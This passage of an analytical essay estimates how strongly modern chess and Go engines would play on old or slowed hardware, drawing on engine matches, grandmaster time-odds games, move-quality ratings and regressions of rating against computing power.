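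Part of the disagreement was a confusion over units. Hyatt then said that 1,000 or 5,000 nodes *per search* would never beat a grandmaster who had three minutes a move. Drost replied that nobody had claimed they would and that the figures were nodes per second, which is 180 times as many nodes at three minutes a move.

Feh agreed with Hyatt about the lowest speeds, and predicted that Stockfish would "never ever" reach grandmaster level at 100 nodes a second. Kaufman called Drost's figure ridiculous and thought 1,000 was at least roughly right. Unlike Feh, he would not say never, and he expected engines eventually to play at grandmaster level with very few nodes.

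### Komodo against grandmasters

Kaufman had better evidence than engine matches, because he had helped arrange games between Komodo and grandmasters. Most of them handicapped Komodo in material. According to *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski*, Komodo beat Victor Mikhalevski 5–1 in January 2016 at odds such as a pawn and two moves. Days later, according to ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016), it started without a pawn against Hikaru Nakamura, then sixth in the world at 2787, and drew the first game. *Man vs. Machine* opens with Komodo's 5–1 loss to David Smerdon in 2020, when it played without a knight. Nobody can convert these material handicaps into a difference in nodes per second.

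The match with Sergey Erenburg can be converted into a rating because Komodo gave up time instead of material. Under the terms in Kaufman (2016), *Next Komodo vs. GM handicap match*, Erenburg, rated 2591, had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move, and Komodo had 3 minutes plus 1 second. Komodo ran on one core of a $750 laptop, did not think on Erenburg's time, played Black in every game, and had no endgame tables and only a three-move opening book. Copeland's *Komodo Beats Erenburg In Time Odds Match* reports that Komodo won three games and drew one.

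Komodo searched 1.36 million nodes a second on that laptop, so with a thirtieth of the time it played as if on a machine searching 45,000. (In 2020 Kaufman remembered a speed nearer 2 million, which would give about 60,000.) A score of 3½ out of 4 against a 2591 player is a performance of about 2930. Kaufman thought about 3000 was likely without the handicaps in colour and openings. Laskos first estimated a bit above 2900, then preferred 2850 because of earlier games, noting that this match had only four games.

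Four games give only a rough estimate of Komodo's strength. If its true level had been 2700 and half the games were drawn, it would still have scored 3½ or better about 15% of the time. Erenburg's impression supports the higher figures. In a post that Ozymandias (2016) quoted in the same thread, Kaufman reported that Erenburg thought Magnus Carlsen might draw most games on these terms but was very unlikely to win even one. Erenburg had an even score against Carlsen from four games.

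Kaufman worked down from this match, first estimating a rating of about 2600 for Komodo at 10,000 nodes a second and for Stockfish 11 at perhaps 5,000. Laskos put Stockfish at 5,000 nodes a second at 2700 or higher, which Kaufman found "not too far out of line" with his experience. Laskos thought that cutting nodes sixfold probably lowers an engine's rating against people at this level by 200 points. That is 77 points per doubling, half of what Feh had measured between two copies of Stockfish.

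Kaufman also ran a smaller trial on a chessboard with Komodo built in and an adjustable speed. He was 72 and said he was no longer of grandmaster strength. In rapid chess, he found Komodo a good opponent at 2,000 nodes a second and far too strong at 10,000. In Blass's thread a few months later, he was reasonably confident that Komodo could match Carlsen or Nakamura in rapid games at time odds of 300 to 1 on one thread of a modern processor, which again comes to about 5,000 nodes a second. Others in that thread put ordinary grandmaster strength anywhere from 1,000 to 150,000 nodes a second. Those estimates differ by more than seven doublings in speed, or about ten years of PC progress at the rate of the 1990s.

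### Ratings from the quality of moves

Regan avoids the shortage of games by rating the moves. The engine Rybka 3 evaluates nearly every legal move in each position of a game, to a reported depth of 13 plies. A statistical model, trained on thousands of games by players rated 1600 to 2700, relates players' move choices to their ratings and allows for the larger mistakes they make when one side is already ahead. Regan can then find the rating that best fits one player's moves in one event, which he calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating. He leaves out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.

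This method uses about 200 moves per side from a six-game match, while the Elo formula uses only the six results. The margins of error are still wide. The margins below are two standard deviations, so if the model is right, the true value should fall within them about 95% of the time. The last two columns convert the ratings and the match scores into the machine's lead.

| Match | Machine's score | Machine, from its moves | Human, from his moves | Lead by moves | Lead by score |
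|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1996 | 2 of 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 | 305 | −120 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3½ of 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 | 265 | 58 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2002 | 4 of 8 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 | 170 | 0 |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, 2003 | 3 of 6 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 | 105 | 0 |
| Fritz X3D–Kasparov, 2003 | 2 of 4 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 | 480 | 0 |
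| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4 of 6 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 | 245 | 120 |

Deep Blue's rating of 2850 happens to equal the one hippke used for Kasparov. Deep Blue's margin runs from 2660 to 3040 and Kasparov's from 2325 to 2845, so it is uncertain which of them was stronger in 1997. Pocket Fritz, a program on a phone, has a rating of 2905 ± 165 from a 2009 tournament, which it won with 9½ points from 10 games. That is 55 points above Deep Blue, but the margins would allow it to be 200 below.

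In all six matches in the table, the machine's lead is larger when estimated from the moves than from the score, by 105 to 480 points. In 1996, for example, Deep Blue's moves rate 305 points above Kasparov's, but it lost 4–2. Chance could hardly produce six differences in the same direction. Regan warns that his method measures accuracy more than the difficulty a player makes for the opponent, and that in practice it measures similarity to Rybka. An engine probably resembles Rybka more than an equally strong human does, which would raise the machines' figures. Machines may also steer people into positions where anyone would play worse, which would lower the human figures. An average of Kasparov's four matches, with more weight on the more precise estimates, puts his play against computers at about 2615, give or take 140, far below his rating against people.

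"Kasparov's level" can mean the 2850 rating he earned over years of tournaments or the level that was enough to beat him in May 1997, which may have been lower. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who charted the progress of chess machines, rated Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750.

### Stockfish 17.1 at 100 nodes a second

By 2025 Stockfish had a neural network, and testers were trying it at speeds that Kaufman had found absurd five years before. Christian Petersen had slowed Stockfish 12 and 13 to 300 to 500 nodes a second on an emulated 1990s Macintosh and matched them against old dedicated chess computers. Stockfish 12 beat one rated 2350 by 41½ to ½, and Stockfish 13 beat another rated 2233 with 52 wins, 4 draws and 3 losses. By the Elo formula, these scores imply ratings of about 3120 for Stockfish 12 and 2650 for Stockfish 13. Kaufman took the 99% score in the first match as setting only a minimum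 rating, and asked for a match at a classical time control against an opponent rated about 2700 on the SSDF list.

A test close to that specification soon followed. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) contains the full account, signed EvilNalu. Its best-known claim is that play becomes superhuman "somewhere around 100 nodes per second", which reached TalkChess when Roman Zhukov quoted it in *The future of computer chess*.

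EvilNalu ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny computer with the processor of a cheap phone from about 2010, where it searched 2,200 nodes a second. To link the result to human ratings, EvilNalu chose Fritz Bahrain, which drew with Kramnik in 2002, as the opponent. It ran on a processor core that gave it about the speed it had in that match, and EvilNalu rated it 2800. Stockfish beat it so heavily in a few classical games that it needed a further handicap, but the old Fritz interface does not allow unequal times. EvilNalu therefore replaced Fritz with Stockfish 1.0, which had performed about 50 rating points better than Fritz in 100 blitz games, and rated it 2850.

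In the main test, Stockfish 1.0 searched 1.8 million nodes a second and had 90 minutes plus 60 seconds a move. Stockfish 17.1 ran on the Pi, slowed to 1,600 nodes a second, and had 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move. This was a thirtieth of the time, to imitate a machine searching about 50 nodes a second with the full clock. Stockfish 17.1 won 22 games, drew 28 and lost 50, for a rating of about 2750. It usually reached good positions, but then failed to convert them or, when short of time, overlooked tactics two to four moves deep. With twice the time, it won 43, drew 33 and lost 24, for a rating of about 2900.

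Each match of 100 games has a margin of error of about 60 points, and so does the blitz match that links the two old engines. The link to human players is much weaker because it rests on eight games between Fritz and Kramnik. If half of those were draws, they fix the rating difference only to within about 190 points. Combined, these errors allow a rating anywhere from 2700 to 3100 for Stockfish at 100 nodes a second. For a comparison with today's players, one might also subtract Kaufman's 100 points.

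Even the bottom of that range is grandmaster strength, so Feh's prediction failed within about five years, though only after Stockfish had changed its evaluation completely. EvilNalu estimated that a 386 would run Stockfish 17.1 at 350 nodes a second and play at a rating above 3000. The speed estimate combined hammerklavier's figure for Stockfish 6 with a measurement that version 17.1 runs at 35% of the older version's speed. A 286 might reach 100 nodes a second. EvilNalu acknowledged that neither machine had enough memory for the network, so the result concerns only processor speed and doesn't show that a real machine of that period could have played this well.

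### What remains of the 1994 date

Hand-written engines, which would fit into an old PC, give better evidence about the 486. The years below are interpolated from the dates and Stockfish speeds of hippke's machines.

| Evidence | Nodes a second | Estimated rating | PCs reached this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo's match with Erenburg | 45,000 | 2850 to 3000 | late 1997 |
| Kaufman's and Laskos's estimates for Stockfish 11 | 5,000 | 2600 to 2700 | 1994 |
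| Feh's engine matches with Stockfish 11 | 2,000 | 2810 to 2990 | 1991 |

Estimates based on human opponents are less favorable to the engines. If each doubling of speed adds 77 points, the claimed rating of 2700 at 5,000 nodes a second implies 2850 at about 20,000, a speed PCs reached in 1996. The Erenburg match gives a date between late 1995, using Kaufman's figure of 3000, and late 1997, using Laskos's 2850. Feh's matches would allow 1991. The year 1994 is within this range, but hippke's calculation of it included a mistake about thinking time that made the date too late and an optimistic reading of the engine scale that may have made it too early.

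A fast 486 searched up to 2,000 nodes a second. It would have played at 2500 to 2600 by the estimates from human games, and at Kasparov's level or above by Feh's. A modern hand-written engine would therefore probably have reached grandmaster strength on a 486, but it is unproven that it would have reached Kasparov's level. There is a decent case that a good PC of 1996 or early 1997 could have matched him, perhaps only months before Deep Blue did.

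More matches between engines can't do much to narrow the uncertainty in comparing their ratings with Kasparov's. That would require a grandmaster to play a slowed engine, and Kaufman said in 2020 that long matches with people were impractical without a sponsor. Twenty classical games with an even score, half of them drawn, would determine the engine's rating to within about 110 points, which still leaves an uncertainty of two years either way.

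## Neural-network engines for chess and Go on small machines

Stockfish 6 could search a thousand positions a second on a 386 because its hand-written evaluation takes little computation. Leela Chess Zero, Leela Zero and KataGo instead run each position through a neural network, which can take billions of multiplications. They examine far fewer positions than Stockfish but evaluate each one much more accurately. A 1990s PC might evaluate a hundred positions per move with a small network, but only one or two with a large one. The strength of these engines on old machines therefore depends on how well the network plays with almost no search.

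DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the first engines of this kind. Its AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, and its AlphaZero later learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. DeepMind kept both programs private, so volunteers wrote open versions, Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) for chess. KataGo, a later Go engine by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available one by 2022.

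### How the network and the search work together

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's design, which the Leela engines largely share. The network takes as input the position, the last few moves and the rules in use. KataGo also supplies some ready-made Go knowledge, such as which stones the opponent can capture by force. The network outputs a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of who will win, called the value.

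The search builds a tree of positions and adds one with each playout. A playout starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not there yet. At each position on the way, it takes the move with the highest score:

score = V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value of the positions examined after the move, from −1 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win. P is the move's probability in the policy, n is the move's number of playouts, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The program then runs the network on the new position and updates the averages along the path.

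Suppose a position has had 100 playouts. Move A has a probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.10 and 80 of the playouts, so its score is 0.10 + 1.1 × 0.5 × 10/81, or 0.17. Move B has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.05 and only 3 playouts, so its score is 0.05 + 1.1 × 0.1 × 10/4, or 0.33. The next playout goes to B, although A has the higher average. If B's average stays at 0.05, B gets six playouts before the search returns to A. If one of them finds a strong continuation, B's average rises and it gets more.

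A playout takes about one run of the network, or less if the program has already evaluated the position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) quotes Wu's estimate that reusing stored results saves 20 to 50% of the work. With a single playout, the network evaluates only the current position and the engine plays the move with the highest probability. Go programmers call this playing without search.

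### What one evaluation costs

Each layer of the network describes every one of the 361 intersections on a Go board with a fixed set of numbers, called channels. To compute one new channel at one intersection, the program multiplies every old channel there and at the eight surrounding intersections by a weight, then adds up the results. With *c* channels,

multiplications per layer = 3 × 3 × *c* × *c* × 361

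Each layer takes 30 million multiplications with 96 channels and 213 million with 256. Layers come in blocks of two, so a network with 6 blocks of 96 channels (6×96) takes about 360 million multiplications per evaluation. A 20×256 network, the size of AlphaZero's, has 40 such layers and takes 8.5 billion. The input and output layers add a few per cent.

| Network | Multiplications | Memory for weights | One evaluation on a 1997 PC | Evaluations in 3 minutes on a 2010 graphics card |
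|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×64 | 0.16 billion | 1.8 MB | 1.6 seconds | 76,000 |
| 6×96 | 0.36 billion | 4 MB | 3.6 seconds | 34,000 |
| 10×128 | 1.1 billion | 12 MB | 11 seconds | 11,000 |
| 15×192 | 3.6 billion | 40 MB | 36 seconds | 3,400 |
| 20×256 | 8.5 billion | 94 MB | 85 seconds | 1,400 |
| 40×256 | 17 billion | 190 MB | 170 seconds | 700 |

The last two columns are estimates, because nobody seems to have timed these networks on such machines. The PC, a 300 MHz Pentium II, can start one floating-point multiplication every two clock cycles, or 150 million a second. The estimates are based on an assumed 100 million a second for well-tuned code.

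The graphics card, Nvidia's GeForce GTX 480, has a theoretical speed of about 670 billion multiplications a second. The table assumes a tenth of that, because KataGo seems to reach about that fraction of the theoretical speed on ordinary processors. The release notes for KataGo 1.6.0, from 2020, list 5 to 20 playouts a second on a processor with networks of 15 or 20 blocks. If the lower speed is for the 20×256 network and the higher one for the 15×192, the processor did 43 to 72 billion multiplications a second.

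The estimated times for the PC could be several times too long. Winograd convolution, which rearranges the sums, needs only a half to a quarter as many multiplications per layer. The Pentium II also has instructions that multiply four pairs of 16-bit numbers at once, which raises its maximum from 150 million to 1.2 billion multiplications a second, provided the network still plays well with its weights rounded to 16 bits. However, even the 6×64 network is too big for the processor's cache, so the chip would often wait for memory, as the 486 did with Stockfish.

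Software is an obstacle too. According to its notes, KataGo's version for processors without recent instructions "should hopefully run just about anywhere", but graphics cards more than a few years old may not work. A 2010 card might need a rewritten program.

### Leela Chess Zero beside Stockfish

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated that Lc0 would play at about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions, and that Stockfish 8 needs about half as much computation to reach that level. If the Lc0 estimate is right, a 1996 home PC could have beaten Kasparov with a neural network too. Commenting on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, hippke added that Lc0 scales slightly better than traditional engines with more computation and worse with less, and suspected that this is partly because of the memory a network needs.

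Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, compared the engines on one scale by playing more than 110,000 games at fixed numbers of nodes per move, most of them at low counts. To link the scale to human ratings, Meloni used Fruit 2.2.1, which was rated 2830 on the SSDF list when running on a 1.2 GHz Athlon. The test PC was about six times as fast, so Meloni gave Fruit 19 minutes for 40 moves instead of two hours.

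Lc0 had a rating above 2200 when it searched one node a move and about 3000 when it searched 100. Stockfish 13 needed somewhat under 100,000 nodes a move to beat Fruit. (Meloni compares this with 200 million nodes a move for Deep Blue, but Deep Blue searched 200 million nodes a second.) Lc0 also gained more than Stockfish from extra nodes until about 10,000 a move, where its rating began to level off. Meloni could not test Lc0 beyond 100,000 nodes a move because, even with a good graphics card, it takes about a thousand times as long per node as Stockfish.

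Running on a graphics card, Lc0 takes about a thousand times longer per node but needs about a thousand times fewer nodes to play near world-champion level. The two differences roughly cancel, which fits hippke's factor of two fairly well.

Without a graphics card, Stockfish has a clear advantage. *LeelaChessZero 0.31.1*, a set of benchmark results from 2024 and early 2025, lists 572 nodes a second on a recent eight-core AMD processor, so 100 nodes take 0.17 seconds. Stockfish would search nearly 7 million nodes in that time on eight cores, based on the 78 million nodes a second that hippke used for the 16-core 5950X. Stockfish 13 needs perhaps 250,000 nodes to play at 3000 on Meloni's scale. Stockfish is therefore more than ten times as efficient on an ordinary processor, although the ratio depends heavily on the size of Lc0's network.

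The same kind of arithmetic makes hippke's estimate of a 3000 rating for a Pentium 200, worked out from old benchmarks, doubtful. A chess network needs less computation than a Go network of the same size because the board has only 64 squares, but a 20×256 network still takes 1.5 billion multiplications per evaluation. A Pentium 200 can do at most 100 million a second, so one evaluation would take at least 15 seconds, and three minutes would allow at most 12. Interpolating between Meloni's figures for 1 and 100 nodes gives a rating of about 2600 for 12 evaluations. A 10×128 network would allow nearly 100 evaluations, but it would evaluate positions less accurately than the network Meloni tested. Reaching 3000 would therefore take a very good small network or much faster arithmetic.

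Meloni also tested Stockfish 13 with NNUE switched off. Below 700 or 800 nodes a move, the hand-written evaluation was at least as good as NNUE. At very high node counts, NNUE needed one-sixteenth as many nodes for the same rating, and it led by about 100 points at 64 million nodes. The hand-written version runs about twice as fast, which cuts the lead to 50 or 60 points at equal time. If Meloni is right about low node counts, NNUE would be a waste of effort on a machine that searches only a few hundred nodes a move. EvilNalu's results with Stockfish 17.1 do not contradict this, because the engine searched several thousand nodes a move, well above the range in which Meloni found no advantage for NNUE.

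### Chess with no search at all

The best networks now play strong chess from a single evaluation of the board. In May 2026 Wizwand's *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament 200 games per pair (test)* listed Leela-CF at 2374 and the convolutional Leela-CNN at 2096 when each plays its policy's top-ranked move. When they score the position after every legal move and pick the best one, their ratings rise to 2466 and 2168. These ratings come from matches among the listed networks, so they may not agree with Meloni's scale or with human ratings.

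Scoring every legal move takes 30 to 40 evaluations instead of one and adds only 70 to 90 points. Meloni's two figures for Lc0 imply a gain of about 120 points per doubling of nodes between 1 and 100, so a 30-node search should add nearly 600. An old machine with time for 30 evaluations should therefore use them for a tree search.

Enlarging the network also takes a lot of computation for the strength it adds. The same list rates networks called AC-9M, AC-136M and AC-270M, presumably named for their millions of weights, at 2044, 2257 and 2299. Going from 9 to 270 million weights adds 255 points, or about 50 per doubling.

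### KataGo with one playout

A single network evaluation per move gives relatively stronger play in Go than in chess. According to a reply to Christiano's post, KataGo ranks 5 dan on the Online Go Server when running on one processor core with one playout per move, and old engines cannot reach this rank even on large computing clusters. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Each rank is worth about one handicap stone, which is an extra move at the start of the game.

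The commenter names no account, so nobody can look up the bot's games. Wang and colleagues give better evidence in their study of how to trick KataGo, where they also estimated its strength without search. On KGS, another Go server, three bots played with a 40×256 KataGo network and no search. They ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on the server, just below a player ranked 39th in Europe and just above one ranked 16th. The network was about 10 Elo points weaker than the best then available.

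Server ranks are a rough measure of playing strength. Some people play less carefully online than in a tournament, and some cheat by using an engine, which inflates the ratings of human accounts. People can also play the same bot repeatedly until they find a weakness.

Wang and colleagues therefore also worked out a rating from games between engines. They began with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which had won all 20 games against four leading professionals with 80,000 playouts a move. They assumed that it would win at least 90% of its games against the world's best player, who had 3845 on a public rating list of professionals. That gives ELF at least 4245, and a later version that was 150 points stronger 4395. An early KataGo network is about equal to this later version, and extrapolation suggests that it loses 834 points when it goes from 80,000 playouts to 1,600. The 2022 network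 without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the early network with 1,600 playouts, which puts it 823 points lower still. The result is

4395 − 834 − 823 = 2738

which Wang and colleagues call the level of a weak professional. By the conversion they use between rating systems, an amateur 5 dan comes out at about 2330.

This chain of estimates is weakest at its start, because a record of 20 wins from 20 games is compatible with a true winning rate of 83%. The point differences also come from games between engines, so self-play inflation may have made them too large and the final rating too low. Both methods still place the network well above 5 dan, so the commenter's claim is believable for a large network, though a small one would be weaker.

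A few playouts raise the network's rating a lot. According to Wang and colleagues, it is rated about 3063 with 8 playouts, which would put it among the world's top 500 players, and it becomes superhuman above 128 playouts. With 512, its rating is about 4500, more than 600 points above the best human's.

A network without search also has weaknesses that its rating doesn't reflect. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that loses to human amateurs but beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games. It gets KataGo to pass, which ends the game, while the opponent still has more points under the strict rules used between computers. Even a program that places stones at random along the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black. This trick stops working well once KataGo has four playouts, and the trained opponent cannot exploit KataGo at 32. An old machine with time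 for a few dozen evaluations would therefore avoid the simplest traps, but another trained opponent, which gets KataGo to let a ring-shaped group be captured, wins most games even at 10 million playouts.

### Go programs before 2015

Go programs of the 2000s and early 2010s, which had no large neural networks, judged a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. The word "playout" originally meant one of these games.

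Faster machines helped these programs less than one might expect. In 2008 MoGo, running on 800 processor cores of a Dutch supercomputer, beat the professional Kim Myungwan with a head start of nine stones. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat another professional, Yoshio Ishida, with a head start of four. Zen reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011 on a 26-core cluster. So the comment about old engines and clusters is too strong, unless 5 dan on the Online Go Server is clearly stronger than 5 dan on KGS.

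The open-source program Pachi shows the effect of hardware most clearly because its programmers reported its rank on two hardware setups. According to Wang and colleagues, it held 2 dan on KGS on a six-core Intel i7, and 3 to 4 dan on 64 machines with 22 threads each, which gave it roughly 200 times as many playouts. The gain converts to 115 to 245 Elo points over nearly eight doublings of playouts, or 15 to 30 points per doubling.

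In matches against other programs, Pachi gained 638 points when its playouts increased from 10,000 to 100,000, or about 190 points per doubling. Against people, it gained at most 30 points per doubling. Part of the difference comes from dividing the search among 64 machines, which wastes some of the work. Self-play inflation probably explains much of the rest.

Go ratings depend on the anchor as much as chess ratings do. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of one copy of AlphaZero by anchoring it to GNU Go, an old program at 10 or 11 kyu, and to two settings of Pachi. The three ratings were 3174, 3419 and 3813. The lowest is about that of a top-300 player, and the highest is almost that of the world's best player. Anchoring to AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol puts the same engine slightly above him.

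Direct games between old programs and KataGo are rare. In *The Many Faces of Go versus KataGo. who has won?*, a user named And reported that Many Faces of Go, an older commercial program, beat KataGo when both were set to 1 dan, with KataGo running in the program KaTrain. KaTrain deliberately weakens KataGo to offer such ranks, so the game doesn't show how Many Faces of Go would do against KataGo with one playout, a match that another user then suggested.

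### Small networks and small machines

The KGS bots used large networks, but much smaller ones now play well too. Wu rated the best network of each size from his first main run at 1,600 playouts, with ELF OpenGo set at 0. The 6×96 network scored −1,276, which he calls strong or top amateur level. The 10×128 network scored −850, the 15×192 scored −329 and the 20×256 scored +76. He considers the last two superhuman.

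A volunteer called lionffen has since made better use of the same amount of computation. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a 6×64 network, posted in April 2025, that may match or beat many of the older 10-block networks at equal playouts. It needs about a seventh of the multiplications of a 10×128 network. A 24×64 network from September 2025 may compete with the old 15-block networks while using 0.64 billion multiplications instead of 3.6 billion.

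These networks have weaknesses. In the 6×64 network, each 3×3 layer carries information one intersection further. Twelve such layers and a 5×5 input layer reach 14 intersections, too few to cross a 19-wide board, so the network may misjudge fights between very large groups. The 24×64 network can play badly when it is behind, since lionffen apparently tuned it to win games between strong engines.

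Users have run neural-network engines on modest hardware for years. One player in *A new run of KataGo released* ran early 6-block Leela Zero networks on a laptop without a separate graphics card and estimated their strength at around 1 dan. Android phones can run KataGo's 10- and 20-block networks. A user in *New android app "BadukAI"* estimated that the 20-block network with 1,200 playouts would rate about 5050 on a human scale, far above any human player. Neither estimate comes from a controlled match, and these laptops and phones are much faster than a 1997 PC.

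### What an old machine could do in Go

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a match in which a current Go engine ran on an old machine. The engine's strength on such a machine has to be inferred from an estimate of how many playouts the machine can run and a rating for that number of playouts.

A 1997 PC with three minutes a move could run the 6×64 network about 110 times. I assume that this network is as strong as the old 10×128 network at equal playouts. Wu puts the older network 850 points below ELF at 1,600 playouts, where ELF is rated about 3560 on Wang and colleagues' chain, so the older network is rated about 2710. Going from 1,600 playouts to 110 loses nearly four doublings. According to KataGo's training site, a doubling of speed may be worth 150 to 250 points, so the loss is 580 to 970 points and the rating is 1740 to 2130, or somewhere from amateur 1 kyu to 3 dan.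 Self-play probably inflates the value of a doubling, which would make the loss too large and this rating too low.

On these figures, an ordinary 1997 PC would play about as well as Pachi did on a six-core machine roughly fifteen years later, but it would still be far weaker than a professional.

The same PC could instead spend almost its whole three minutes on one evaluation of the 40×256 network, which has a rating of 2738 without search. If the estimates are right, this would be much stronger than 110 playouts with the small network. The main obstacle is memory. The weights take 190 MB, or 47 MB if rounded to 8 bits, and home PCs of the time often had about 32 MB, so the program would have to read weights from the hard disk at every move. This would be slow but possible.

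Bigger machines would do better. IBM put Deep Blue's speed at 11.38 billion floating-point operations a second. Half of those would be multiplications in a network, so its ordinary processors could run the 40×256 network in three seconds, or about 60 times in three minutes. Interpolating between Wang and colleagues' ratings for 8 and 512 playouts gives a rating of about 3760 for 60 playouts, nearly the level of the best human in 2022. In principle, Deep Blue could have played Go at the top human level in 1997 without its chess chips. This assumes that the processors could share the work without loss and reach their full rated speed, neither of which would have happened in practice.

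The case for the 2010 graphics card is stronger because there is more room for error. It would manage about 700 playouts with the 40×256 network. Even at a fifth of that speed, it would manage about 140, just above the 128 at which Wang and colleagues consider the network superhuman. Gaming PCs probably had a hardware overhang in Go at least five years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, although training the network takes far more computation than running it. Newer networks would widen the margin. In August 2026, KataGo switched to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, and its developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models.

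Tests on a modern machine can show which moves an engine would choose on an old machine with few playouts, as with Stockfish at a fixed number of nodes. A rating measured with one playout or 100 applies to any machine that can complete that many in the time allowed.

The estimate of how many playouts a Pentium II would complete could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, depending on the machine's memory and on how well a programmer uses its 16-bit instructions. At 150 to 250 Elo points per doubling of playouts, that is an error of 300 to 500 points, or two to four amateur ranks. Timing the 6×64 network on a working Pentium II, where one evaluation should take a second or two, would remove most of this uncertainty.

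## Estimates from rating histories and a similar test on logic solvers

Old ratings and machine speeds are on record, so one can also estimate hardware's share of progress without running any engine. The broadest attempt is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) by Neil Thompson of MIT (not the Ken Thompson who built Belle), Ge and Manso, which uses results from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. It attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields to computing power, with chess at 88% and Go at 49%. The chess figure is far above the 17% to 50% from the matches between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13.

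### A line through sixty years of chess programs

The chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Thompson and colleagues looked up a rating and a speed in positions per second for each program. Until 2006 the ratings come from games against people, and after that from the World Computer Chess Championship, so the series switches from the human rating scale to the engine scale.

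Their model is an economist's production function:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × IT^γ

Here Y is performance, L labour, K ordinary capital, IT computing power, and A everything else, including better algorithms. Labour and ordinary capital changed little over the period, so they relate performance to computing power alone. That leaves A in the error term, although A was growing too. For 31 chess programs the best straight line is

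rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

In chess, each tenfold increase in speed goes with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, the fitted line predicts a rating of 3,087, about 240 points above the one Regan calculated from Deep Blue's 1997 moves. The line's typical error is 180 points. The Go estimate uses 104 results since 1990, with speed in billions of operations a second. Its slope is almost the same, at 246 points per tenfold increase, but its typical error is nearly 400 points.

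They also fitted the production function directly, with the logarithm of the rating on the left. This gives γ = 0.05 for both games, so doubling the computing power raises a rating by about 3.5%. But a percentage of an Elo rating means little, since only the differences between ratings count. The choice of formula also affects the headline figures. In this version, computing power explains 80% for chess and 63% for Go.

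The 88% and 49% are R² values, which measure the share of the variation in ratings that the line accounts for, not the share of the gains that came from hardware. Chess programs became 38% faster each year, or 0.14 powers of ten, which is worth 34 points at 242 points per tenfold speedup. The programs gained 37.6 points a year altogether, so by this count hardware contributed 90%. The same calculation for Go gives 71 of 84 points a year, or 85%, compared with an R² of 49%. Go's R² is lower because programs on similar hardware differed so much in strength.

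None of this shows that hardware caused the rating gains. Suppose that a tenfold speed-up is worth only 121 points and that better software adds 17 points a year on any machine. Speed grows tenfold in about seven years, during which software adds another 121 points. A plot of rating against speed would then show 242 points per tenfold speed-up, with an equally tight fit, even though half of those points came from software.

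*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how much harder it is to separate the effects of two causes when they are correlated. If their correlation is ρ, *n* observations separate the effects only as well as *n* × (1 − ρ²) observations would if the causes were uncorrelated. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, the calendar year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of chess programs' speed. If software improved steadily over the years, the 31 chess programs are equivalent to about four observations with uncorrelated causes, and the 104 Go results to about 27.

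Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading with two arguments. Scientists in all five fields have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results, and the owners of these systems would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power if it did not help. Both points are fair, and every test of engines at a series of reduced speeds confirms the first. But these experiments also measure how much a speed-up improves results, and that can be compared with the slope of the line.

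In chess, a doubling of computing power adds fewer rating points at higher speeds. By Laskos's rule of thumb for Houdini 3, a doubling is worth 73 points at about 7 million nodes a move but only 42 at a billion, so software would account for roughly two fifths of the slope on the fastest recent machines. The mismatch is larger in Go, where Pachi gained at most 30 points per doubling against people but the line rises 74. Programmers introduced a much better search method in 2006 and neural networks around 2015, while computers were also becoming more powerful, so gains from software show up in the line as gains from hardware.

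A standard check is to compare changes instead of levels, testing whether programs with bigger jumps in computing power over their predecessors also show bigger jumps in rating. This mostly removes any steady trend that computing power and rating share. The relationship holds up fairly well in Go, at 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power, though computing power now explains only 24% of the variation. In chess the slope falls to 93 points, give or take 55, and the share of variation explained falls to 3%. The chess check may itself be faulty. It uses 82 changes, more than 31 programs can provide, and its typical error is 1,767 points, more than the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster. The chess result is therefore not evidence against an effect of hardware, but it doesn't support the 88% figure either.

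### The Swedish list and its new machine

The rating list of the SSDF, the Swedish testers who rated the Mephisto, has for decades been the standard public record of chess programs' strength. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) takes its figures for 1985 to 2023 largely from this list. The testers play the games at home on their own computers, at two hours for 40 moves, and keep to a few standard machines. As long as the standard machine stays the same, gains at the top of the list come from software. When the testers buy a new one, the gains also include several years of hardware progress at once.

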